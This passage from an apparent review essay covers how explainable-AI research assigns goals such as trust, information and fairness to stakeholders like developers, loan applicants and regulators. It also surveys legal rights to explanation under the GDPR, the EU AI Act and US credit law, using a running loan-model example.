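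One likely reason for the mismatch is that informativeness was much easier to claim. Most of the papers under that heading aimed to extract information about a model's inner relations, which researchers can do without checking whether anyone learned from it. To show that explanations lead to justified trust, researchers need participants, a task, and both good and bad models for the participants to judge. The counts are only a rough guide to what researchers did. The nine papers under trustworthiness include Lipton's critique, although Lipton questions whether trust is a clear goal. When researchers did measure trust, its link to explainability was modest. Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2.

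The audience column shows that the supposedly general goals were already tied to particular groups in 2019. But the survey's category "users affected by model decisions" combines people who use a model, such as loan officers, with people affected by its decisions, such as loan applicants. The fairness row also leaves out developers, even though Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later identify the model's designer as the one who can use explanations to discover hidden links between inputs and protected attributes.

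### Can explainability guarantee fairness?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that, from a social standpoint, explainability can be considered "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness". They reason that an explanation shows which relations affect a result, so people can examine the model for bias. An explanation could guarantee fairness only if it revealed the bias, people agreed that the bias was unfair, and someone corrected it.

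The loan model shows how the first step can fail. The refused applicant lost 6 points relative to the average for having lived only two years at the same address. Neither that figure nor the full formula shows whether frequent moves are more common in one ethnic group, because finding out requires data about the population. If a regulator with that data found unequal approval rates, an explanation could help show which input was responsible.

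The second step requires choosing a definition of fairness, which an explanation cannot settle. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe three criteria for group fairness, which are equal approval rates, equal error rates, and equal reliability of approvals, meaning that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. They point out that a model cannot always meet all three. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in another. A model that approved exactly those people would make no errors in either group, but its approval rates would be 80% and 50%. To approve 65 in each group, the bank would have to refuse 15 people in the first group who would have repaid, and lend to 15 in the second who would not. The applicants and the bank could fully understand both policies and still disagree about which is fair.

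The third step requires that the bank be willing to change its model or that a regulator be able to force it to. The bank might also prefer an explanation that hides the problem. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite research showing that post-hoc methods can produce fair-looking explanations of unfair models, and they state elsewhere in the survey that responsible AI must address fairness and privacy as well as explainability. Those passages are hard to reconcile with the word "guarantee". Doshi-Velez and Kim's claim that explanations can help people check for unfairness is easier to defend, though experiments are needed to show how often people succeed.

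Explainability and fairness were already closely linked outside research. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a review of 32 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other organizations. Explainability appeared in 28 of them, and 26 of those 28 also discussed fairness. This shows that organizations wanted both, but not that one produces the other.

Later surveys continued to state the goals in general terms. Gohel, Singh and Mohanty (2021) write in *Explainable AI* that explainable AI can provide trustworthiness and informativeness and promote fairness. They connect fairness to the "bias-variance trade off", but "bias" there means the error a model makes because it is too simple for its data. A bank could reduce that error and still discriminate against some applicants.

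## 2018 to 2026: goals assigned to particular stakeholders

By 2018, researchers still had not agreed on what "explainable" and "interpretable" meant. Preece and colleagues thought this was because several communities used the words for different purposes. An explanation that satisfied one community could be useless to another, so it made little sense to call a system explainable without saying to whom.

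### Communities and roles

Preece and colleagues describe four communities. Developers want to test and repair a particular application. Theorists want to understand how neural networks behave in general. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance that systems are fair and that someone is accountable for them. Users have to decide what to do with an output and sometimes have to justify what they did. The first three write most of the literature on explainable AI, and users generally do not contribute to it.

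These communities also check different things. Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system was built correctly, from validation, which checks that it was the right system to build. In the loan example, a developer could verify that the program subtracts 0.8 points for each percentage point of debt ratio. Validation would include checking whether a bank should count years at an address at all. Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists concentrate on verification and prefer explanations drawn from a model's inner workings. Users and ethicists care more about what the system does, and often get more from post-hoc explanations such as similar cases.

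Preece and colleagues acknowledge that this may overgeneralize. It also means that the people least able to check an explanation get the kind most likely to be unfaithful. Preece and colleagues therefore want providers of approximate explanations to tell users and ethicists clearly that the explanations are approximate.

They propose a single explanation in layers. Suppose a wildlife monitoring system labels a photograph "gorilla". The first layer highlights the parts of the photograph that most affected the label, which is useful to developers and theorists. The second identifies those parts as features of a gorilla, so that developers and users can see that the system was right for the right reasons. The third shows users and ethicists that the system does not mistake photographs of humans for gorillas. Each layer links to the one below, so a company would find it harder to give customers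 an explanation unrelated to what its engineers saw.

The weakness of this scheme is its very broad idea of a user. In an example about an insurance company, the employee who operates the AI tool, the company's director and the client who wants a policy are all users. The same five researchers drew finer distinctions that year in *Interpretable to Whom?*, with Richard Tomsett as first author. They identified six roles, which would look like this in the loan case:

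- creators, such as the developers who trained the model
- operators, such as a clerk who enters applications
- executors, such as the loan officer who makes a decision based on the score
- decision subjects, such as the applicant
- data subjects, such as past borrowers whose records the bank used for training
- examiners, such as an auditor or ombudsman

The five groups that Langer and colleagues later adopted do not include data subjects as a separate group, although their interests can differ from those of the other groups. For example, a refused loan applicant might learn a lot from seeing a similar past case, but the borrower in that case may not want a stranger to see their income and debts.

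### From explanation to a stakeholder's aim

Langer and colleagues collected 29 aims from more than 100 publications and asked how an explanation could serve any of them. In their account, a method first produces information, for example that the debt ratio lowered the applicant's score by 8 points relative to the average. A person then uses this information to understand the model or the decision. The applicant might notice that the bank's figure for the debt ratio is surprisingly high. Finally, this understanding helps the person achieve an aim. The applicant might find that the bank has counted a car loan they have already repaid, and ask for a correction.

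An explanation can fail at any step. The method may produce the wrong information, the applicant may not understand it, or the applicant may understand it but have no way to appeal. An explanation's usefulness also depends on the circumstances. A loan officer with a long queue will take in less than one with more time, and technical detail that helps an experienced developer can confuse a new one. People also have more reason to want an explanation after a refusal than after an approval.

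Stakeholders sometimes rely on someone else to study a system's explanations for them. A regulator may never use the bank's system directly, so a developer might study the explanations and report to the regulator. The developer then needs to understand the model well enough to explain it to someone else, which may require more understanding than fixing a bug would.

Langer and colleagues insist that an explanation must produce understanding to achieve any other aim. This seems too strong for the aim of acceptance, because Bilgic and Mooney's book experiment showed that an explanation can persuade people while misinforming them. The claim is more convincing for aims such as debugging a model or contesting a decision, which are hard to achieve without learning something true.

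For each of these aims, Langer and colleagues distinguish between the system having a property (the "substantial" part of satisfying the aim) and a person being able to check it (the "epistemic" part). A regulator who establishes that a model's use of years at an address disadvantages one ethnic group has achieved the epistemic part, but the model remains just as unfair until someone changes it.

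How closely the two parts are linked depends on the aim. If a loan officer wants to stay independent, understanding the score helps them judge how independent they are and decide more freely. If a regulator wants the system to meet ethical standards, understanding helps only indirectly, by showing what needs fixing. With trust, one part can increase while the other decreases. A person who learns when a system fails can better decide whether to trust it, but may trust it less, as happened with the students in the husky experiment.

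The distinction helps designers diagnose why an explanation failed. If applicants still consider a bank's decisions unfair after receiving explanations, the bank should first find out whether they understood the explanations. If they did not, it can change the content or format. But if applicants understand that the bank considers how long they have lived at their address, and object to that rule, clearer explanations will not help. The bank would have to change the model or defend the rule.

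The model is more a research plan than a finding. Most of the publications that Langer and colleagues reviewed only claimed that explanations would serve these aims. When a publication did not specify who held an aim, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a group, mostly by common sense.

### Knowledge instead of roles

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to deriving people's needs from their roles. A doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of a diagnosis system, but they know different things about medicine and need different explanations. An auditor may want as much detail about individual cases as a developer does, without a developer's training. A person's needs can also change as they get used to a system, even if their job stays the same.

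Sorting people from "novice" to "expert" leaves out much of what they know from experience. Suresh and colleagues instead distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge is theory learned through education. Instrumental knowledge is skill in applying theory and using tools. Personal knowledge comes from living and working in a particular setting, and includes memories and values. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject the data describes, or the wider social setting, which makes nine combinations.

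In the loan case, a developer may have formal and instrumental knowledge of machine learning, and a loan officer may have both kinds about lending. An applicant who has moved four times in five years because landlords kept selling the property has personal knowledge of what "years at address" really measures. Preece and colleagues point out that some biases lie outside a system's scope even though they are common knowledge elsewhere.

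Suresh and colleagues then describe people's needs separately, in three layers:

- **Goals** are long-term. There are two, understanding the model and trusting it, and nobody can achieve them directly.
- **Objectives** are what people try to do in the shorter term. The seven are improving a model, complying with rules, deciding how to act on an output, justifying that action, finding out how one's data is used, learning about a subject, and contesting a decision.
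- **Tasks** are the immediate steps. The five are judging how reliable a prediction is, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behavior, finding out what information the model uses, finding out how different factors influence the output, and learning the model's strengths and limits.

One task can serve several objectives. An explanation that helps people detect discrimination could help an applicant contest a loan refusal and help a loan officer decide whether to follow the score. Different groups can also share an objective. Lawyers and activists may want to contest decisions made about other people, and patients may notice errors that developers missed.

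Suresh and colleagues expect trust to grow through repeated experience with a model, or through regulations and standards. An applicant might reasonably trust the bank's model because an independent body has inspected it, without reading an explanation. An experiment that shows people one explanation and then measures their trust may miss both sources of trust.

Suresh and colleagues also set a high standard for informativeness. They consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it describes the model and its data but not the social history behind them. That history includes redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighborhoods, often because of their race. Feature attribution could not supply it, because the history isn't in the model. Similarly, MYCIN's tetracycline rule did not include the medical reason behind it.

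To test the framework, Suresh and colleagues classified 58 papers on interpretability. They found people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning in 23 papers and people with formal knowledge of it in 15. Only two papers mentioned the intuition that people develop by working with models. The framework is useful for exposing such gaps but less practical for assigning responsibilities. For example, a law can give rights to everyone whose loan application a bank refuses, but hardly to everyone with personal knowledge of borrowing.

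### How the three goals differ between groups

The table below shows what trust, information and fairness mean for each of the five groups, drawing on the aims described by Langer et al. and Suresh et al.

| Group | Trust | Information | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | check that the model works as intended | find errors in the model and gaps in its training data | find and remove sources of bias |
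| Deployers | get staff to accept a system that works | confirm that the system is safe and lawful | comply with discrimination law |
| Users | know when to follow an output and when to overrule it | relate the output to what they know about the case | justify a decision to the person it affects |
| Affected people | judge whether to accept a decision or contest it | learn which facts counted and what would change the result | receive fair treatment in their own case |
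| Regulators | establish whether the system deserves trust | trace who is responsible for an error | compare the system's treatment of different groups |

The fairness column combines two kinds of evidence. Langer and colleagues expect affected people to need explanations of single decisions, and regulators to need explanations of the whole model. Either group could be satisfied without the other. For example, a bank might approve the same share of women and men but still have refused one woman because of a typing error.

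The bank's and the applicant's interests conflict over trust. Suppose the bank can send either a polite letter saying that the application did not meet its criteria, or one that lists the figures it used and how each affected the score. The second letter gives the applicant grounds to object if the debt ratio is wrong, but the bank then has to investigate the objections. If the bank judges its letters by how few people complain, it will probably choose the first.

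Some evidence suggests that being open about a system can reduce people's acceptance of it. Langer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who received additional information about an automated system for selecting job applicants found it more transparent but accepted it less. A company that uses such a system may therefore face a conflict between two of its own aims, obeying laws that require transparency and getting people to accept the system.

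Some of what stakeholders want may not be legitimate. Langer and colleagues give the example of drivers who would want an autonomous car to favor their own survival in an accident, which may be neither moral nor legal. Someone has to decide which aims are legitimate, and Langer and colleagues leave this to ethics and law.

### What interviews found

In practice, organizations used explanations for far fewer purposes. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley summarizes a 2020 study by Bhatt and colleagues of explainable AI deployments. The study covered 20 commercial and non-profit organizations and included interviews with roughly 30 people. Most of the deployments were internal and supported engineering. Engineers and research scientists mainly used explanations as "sanity checks" to see whether a model was relying on a misleading pattern.

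The organizations mostly used methods that explain one output at a time, such as feature attribution. Some people wanted explanations of a model's overall reasoning but said these were much harder to produce. The organizations struggled to give explanations to end users because of privacy risks and because good enough information was hard to produce in real time. Above all, they were unclear about what the explanations were for.

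Newman adds that engineers may have little incentive to tell outsiders where their models go wrong. The interviews can't show how much of the gap is due to reluctance rather than technical difficulty, since people are more likely to mention technical difficulty to a researcher. The result fits Preece and colleagues' earlier description of a literature that represented developers well but not users.

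To explain the gap, Newman compares the goals of engineering, deployment and governance, using one document for each. Only the engineering document emphasizes control over the system, and only the governance document emphasizes people's ability to influence decisions about them. Newman concludes that current methods mostly serve two engineering goals, ensuring that a system works and improving its performance. The comparison is only a rough guide because one document can't represent a whole field.

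Newman also gives an example of an explanation that lowered trust. Students in England learned that a simple algorithm had assigned their exam grades based partly on their schools' past results, which favored rich schools. They understood this and were outraged, and protests followed. The information was useful to the students because it gave them grounds to object, but it was a failure for the authorities, who wanted them to accept the grades.

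In another 2020 study that Newman describes, 20 design practitioners at IBM reported that existing explanation methods largely failed to meet users' expectations. The designers also had to balance explanation against other aims, such as protecting proprietary data and making a product smooth to use. Andrea Brennen asked 60 stakeholders what they wanted from explainable AI and found several distinct uses for it, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust.

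In *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that everyone wants explanations. They held interviews averaging 23 minutes with 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The others were indifferent or not interested. This is striking because one question was somewhat leading, asking for experiences in which more knowledge would have helped.

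Many of the professionals preferred to explore a system themselves by changing its inputs and seeing what happened. They often cared less about a model's inner workings than about what data went into it and whether that data matched their own situation. They wanted to know how the system fails and when it is near the limits of what it can handle. Several wanted to talk to the developers, and one sometimes learned more from YouTube than from official explanations.

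Many interviewees also had to explain systems to other people. One described giving a military commander an answer without really knowing how the system had reached it. They would test how the answer changed with the inputs, or compare it with a separate analysis. An explanation that satisfied the interviewee might still not have answered the commander's questions.

All but one of the interviewees brought up trust, but the consent form had already mentioned trust and "black boxes", which weakens this evidence. Their comments about trust are more informative. They based their trust partly on the vendor, the developers and the training data, and some were suspicious of vendors who had promised too much. Explaining a single output would not resolve such doubts.

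The sample was small, 16 of the 18 participants were men, and all had postgraduate degrees. The researchers chose people for their professional experience with AI, so the interviews provide little evidence about loan applicants, who usually can't explore the bank's model or call its developers.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that it may be impractical to match one kind of explanation to each stakeholder group. All but two of the interviewees had experience in more than one role. People in different groups sometimes wanted the same explanation, and people in the same group wanted different ones. This is a good reason not to design one fixed explanation for users and another for developers.

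Stakeholder groups are still worth keeping because they also describe a person's position in a particular decision, which determines what that person can do with an explanation. A loan officer and an applicant who was refused a loan may have the same education and want the same facts, but only the officer can overrule the score. Roles therefore help establish what an explanation should enable someone to do, while Suresh and colleagues' kinds of knowledge help establish what form it should take.

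### Scoresheets, design steps and tasks

Later work tried to turn these needs into requirements designers could follow. An early model was P7001, a transparency standard from IEEE, a professional body for engineers. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes the standard's five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, and the table shows the one for end users, with a loan officer as the example.

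| Level | What end users receive | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | a score with no further information |
| 1 | general information about how the system works | a manual that lists the model's inputs |
| 2 | the same information in interactive form | a manual that the officer can question |
| 3 | answers to "why?" about specific cases | why this applicant scored 40 |
| 4 | answers to "what if?" | what the score would be with a debt ratio of 15% |
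| 5 | continuous explanation that adapts to the user | less detail as the officer gains experience |

The levels describe what a system provides, which makes them easy to check, but they do not measure whether anyone understands it. MYCIN came close to level 3 in the 1970s, but Clancey found that its answers helped students little. The standard's groups also differ from those in most research. In its own medical example, the end users are clinicians, so patients presumably count as members of the wider public.

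Winikoff and colleagues considered P7001 too brief on explanation and wrote a more detailed scoresheet. It records whether people can reach the developers, see the training data, and find out how the system works and how well it performs. It also records which questions the system can answer about particular outputs and, unlike P7001, how reliable the explanations are and why. They chose not to divide the scoresheet by stakeholder, citing Hoffman and colleagues' interviews. But whoever fills it in must first identify the stakeholders and their goals, since an older person with a robot at home needs less information about it than the agency that certifies it.

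Winikoff and colleagues applied the scoresheet to six systems, including ChatGPT, which they asked to recommend activities for visitors to a city. ChatGPT could answer many types of question about its recommendations, but they found no information on any steps to ensure that the answers reflected its actual reasons. By contrast, a robot planner kept reliable records, but developers had to construct explanations from them by hand. A single score for "explainability" would have hidden this difference. Only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet, so it isn't clear whether other people would complete it the same way.

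Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, propose that designers decide who needs an explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. In their example, a hospital model estimates whether a patient with heart failure will return within 30 days, and they choose a clinician as the recipient of the explanation. They select SHAP to show which factors mattered for the individual patient, because the clinician has to act on that patient's result. They suggest a ranked bar chart because the clinician has little time.

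They then criticize their own design for choosing the clinician and leaving out the patient, whom the decision affects most. SHAP may show that earlier hospital stays raised the estimate without showing that such stays are related to poverty. Dhar and colleagues argue more generally that developers get detailed explanations while affected people often get vague ones, which may make them comply without letting them challenge a decision.

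A related weakness of their scheme is that it rates "subjects", such as patients and bank customers, as low in both technical and domain knowledge. Suresh and colleagues would object that a patient who has lived with heart failure for years knows things about it that a clinician does not. The hospital case is also a thought experiment, so it shows how a designer might reason but not whether the chart would help clinicians make better decisions.

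Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) extended explanation to the whole process of building a model. Their paper, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, lists 112 questions that people might ask about the data, the analysis, the training, the output and the quality of the result. This meets the demand for information about data that Hoffman and colleagues found. But the questions are for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, who all work with the model or its results. An applicant may have quite different reasons from an analyst for asking about the bank's data.

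*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) tries to produce testable tasks. Its premise is that some aims depend on others. Accountability depends on faithfulness, for example, because a regulator can't hold a bank accountable using an explanation that misrepresents the model. Experts first choose a few final aims and map what these depend on. They then assess whether each item on the map has a clear definition, a formal statement, a working algorithm and a way to measure success. The gaps become research tasks.

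The paper examines two cases, human oversight of an AI system and a mandatory legal audit. In the oversight case, researchers can already test faithfulness without human participants, for instance by changing an input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. But "understandability" and "effectiveness", which are closer to a stakeholder's experience, still lack precise definitions.

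Some of the resulting tasks are still very broad. Defining and validating measures of effective explanation through psychological studies, for example, could occupy a research group for years. The maps also depend on expert judgment, so another team might draw them differently. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* acknowledges this and notes that the method lacks large-scale empirical validation.

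### How rarely researchers test explanations with people

Researchers based most of these frameworks on other publications. They named applicants, patients and regulators as stakeholders and assigned goals to them, usually without asking them. Hoffman and colleagues call many such assignments speculative. The assignments may still be correct, since researchers don't need a survey to know that a refused applicant might want to know why. Common sense is less reliable on harder questions, such as whether applicants prefer a counterfactual to a list of attributions, or which of the two would help them notice an error.

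The same lack of evidence affects explanation methods. Langer and colleagues reported in 2021 that only a minority of papers on explanation methods also evaluated them. In 2025, Simone Stumpf complained at a seminar in Germany that many studies of explainable AI never involve people. A 2025 study of the literature by Suh and colleagues found that very few papers on explainable AI tested explanations with people.

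Even when researchers run tests, they often measure different things. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a seminar report, summarizes a review in which Timo Speith found nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications. Many overlapped in meaning or were different names for the same idea. At the seminar, Nava Tintarev pointed out that researchers had rarely repeated one another's studies. It is therefore hard to tell whether a result about one group of people would hold for another.

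The seminar's participants recommended measuring both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually understand it. For example, a loan officer could rate their own understanding and then predict the system's scores for several new applicants. If the officer is confident but predicts poorly, the explanation has created a false sense of understanding. With only a satisfaction questionnaire, researchers would have counted that explanation as a success.

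## 2018 to 2026: legal rights to an explanation

While researchers debated who needed which explanation, legislators gave some stakeholders legal rights to information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects people whose personal data an organization uses, such as refused loan applicants. Later rules entitled companies that deploy AI systems to other information. US lenders have had to give applicants reasons for a refusal since the 1970s.

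### The GDPR and the dispute over its meaning

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organization to tell people about automated decision-making when it collects their data, whether from them or from someone else. Article 15 lets people request the same information later. In each case the organization must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

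Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

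Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recital 71, a paragraph of the regulation's preamble, has a similar list of safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". One of its examples of an automated decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they do not create duties by themselves.

This drafting led to a dispute before the GDPR applied. In a 2016 paper, *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the law would in effect create such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. Someone could then ask, for example, whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority.

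Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. Organizations must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before making any decision, so that information can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, and the three argued that it should mean the same thing. Legislators had also considered putting the right to an explanation in the binding text, but left it in the recital.

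This reading was careful, but the step from Articles 13 and 14 to Article 15 is open to doubt. Someone who asks about the logic after a refusal can be told about that refusal, so the same words may reasonably require more information once a decision has been made.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more.

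The company lost in October 2019. It had explained the score by saying that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the Austrian court considered too little for CK to understand the result. Even after the ruling, the company provided no further explanation, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had already done enough.

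CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the year around her assessment, so that CK could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received indicated very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

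The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and its result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The court used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that the recital was not enough by itself. However, the court found that the binding text required more than they had expected.

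Under the judgment, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from this duty. The company also cannot simply send her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The expert's list is therefore a poor guide to what CK should receive, though the judgment does not forbid a company to include its formula.

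The court suggested that, for a credit profile like this one, the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Such a statement closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in 2017.

The word "actually" means that the explanation must also be faithful. If the real assessment differed from the "equally weighted" one that Dun & Bradstreet described to CK, the company has to explain the difference. An explanation that is both faithful and brief is easy to give for a model with four parameters but much harder for a large neural network, and the judgment does not settle how much a company may leave out.

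A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The court rejected this rule because EU law requires the authority or court to weigh the interests in each case.

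This gives someone a chance to check a company's account without publishing its formula, but it depends on authorities that can examine a model competently and reasonably fast. When the 2025 judgment came, more than five years had passed since CK won in the Austrian court, and the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling to her case.

The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign every refusal. But in December 2023 the same court had held in *SCHUFA Holding* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having an officer merely confirm the score would therefore probably not exempt the bank's refusals. If the officer properly considered each case, the refusals might be exempt, and the applicant would need to rely on a different right.

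### The AI Act's duties to deployers and affected people

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI systems much like other products that have to meet safety rules. Most of its duties fall on deployers and on providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

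Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy and limitations. If the bank had bought its loan model from a software company, the company would have to give this information to the bank but not to the applicant. If the bank had built the model for itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and Article 13 would not require it to inform anyone outside the bank.

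Even the people who work with a system receive little attention in the Act. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care when beds run short. The system predicts, for example, how much longer a patient will need to stay, but clinicians always make the decision. The Act requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively, but it sets no technical requirements based on what a clinician needs to know. Hummel and colleagues see this as an opportunity for explainable AI researchers to represent users' needs, but acknowledge that explanation methods alone cannot satisfy the Act.

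Article 86 gives affected people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right covers a loan refusal by an officer who read the system's score and considered the case. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so in lending it mainly fills the gap left by the GDPR.

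Articles 13 and 86 were both due to apply to credit models from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. It postpones Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and the other uses on the same list, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It does not postpone Article 86, so the affected person's right formally applies from the Act's general starting date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still gives as 2 August 2026.

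Article 86 may not help loan applicants for some time. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before then, unless the design changes significantly afterward. Read literally, this exempts a bank that uses any credit model available today, even after 2027, if the design stays the same.

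A court might interpret the exemption more narrowly. The preamble's explanation of it is mostly about giving providers time to comply, whereas Article 86 concerns what a deployer tells an affected person. But an applicant could still have trouble knowing when to use the right, because the Omnibus postponed Article 26 together with Article 13. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision.

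### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to give their reasons in an adverse action notice, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that the reasons must be "specific", include the "principal reason(s)" and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. According to the circular, these notices help prevent and identify discrimination and help people correct mistakes or improve their credit.

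The applicant therefore does not have to show that the decision was automated. But the notice can be very short, because the official commentary on the regulation that implements the law does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

The commentary also lets lenders choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. The feature attribution in the loan example makes the same comparison, and the notice would list debt ratio, length of residence and income, in that order.

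Alternatively, the lender can use the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the approval threshold. Suppose these borderline applicants have an average income of 50,000, a debt ratio of 22% and 1.8 years at their address. The refused applicant has been at their address for two years, slightly longer than this average, so the notice would list only debt ratio and income. Both notices would describe real shortfalls, but the applicant would learn only from the first that the lender counts frequent moves against people.

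The CFPB had issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In 2022 it warned lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that they could not just pick the closest item on a sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025).

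The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general reasons for the withdrawal, such as reducing compliance costs, and does not criticize either circular in particular. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The law and the regulation remain in place, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. However, the CFPB announced that it would limit enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritize cases against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. Other federal regulators and the states share some of its powers and could still act.

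The CFPB's position in 2026 is harder to establish. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), a trade-press article from July, reports that the CFPB still expects lenders to meet their disclosure duties when they use machine learning or proprietary models. The CFPB took the same position in the withdrawn circulars, and the article may be describing those, so it is weak evidence of new guidance.

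In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The warning is relevant to the loan model because the number of years at an address is similar to a rental history. PYMNTS adds that when someone is refused credit because of their rental history, their rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

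From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Banks that refuse a loan will also have to show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct errors. An applicant could then discover that their debt ratio wrongly includes a repaid car loan, an error that a federal notice giving "debt ratio" as the reason might not reveal.

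### What the loan applicant could learn

The table applies each rule to the loan model, assuming that the rule is in force and covers the decision.

| Rule | An explanation that would probably satisfy it | What the applicant could not learn from it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | the data used, how each input affected the score, and that a debt ratio of 17.5% would have brought approval | how the bank treated other applicants | contestation |
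| AI Act, Article 13 | instructions to the bank on what a score means and how accurate it is | anything the bank does not pass on | information for the deployer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | that the officer relied on a score 10 points below the threshold, mainly because of the debt ratio | perhaps what would change the result | contestation |
| US adverse action notice | "debt ratio, length of residence, income" | how much each factor counted, or how close the application came | information, with some help in detecting errors and discrimination |
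| Colorado's law | the income, debt ratio and years at address that the model used | how the model weighed them | correction of errors |

The GDPR offers this applicant the most, though it helps more with some complaints than others. If the debt ratio on file is wrong, the applicant can correct it and ask for a new decision. If the ratio is right, the applicant can still ask a human to reconsider, but the GDPR does not oblige that person to approve the loan.

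The applicant also has to take the bank's word that a debt ratio of 17.5% would have been enough, since only someone with access to the model can rerun it. Similarly, a US applicant whose notice leaves out length of residence cannot tell whether the omission results from a permitted comparison or from the bank hiding an awkward reason.

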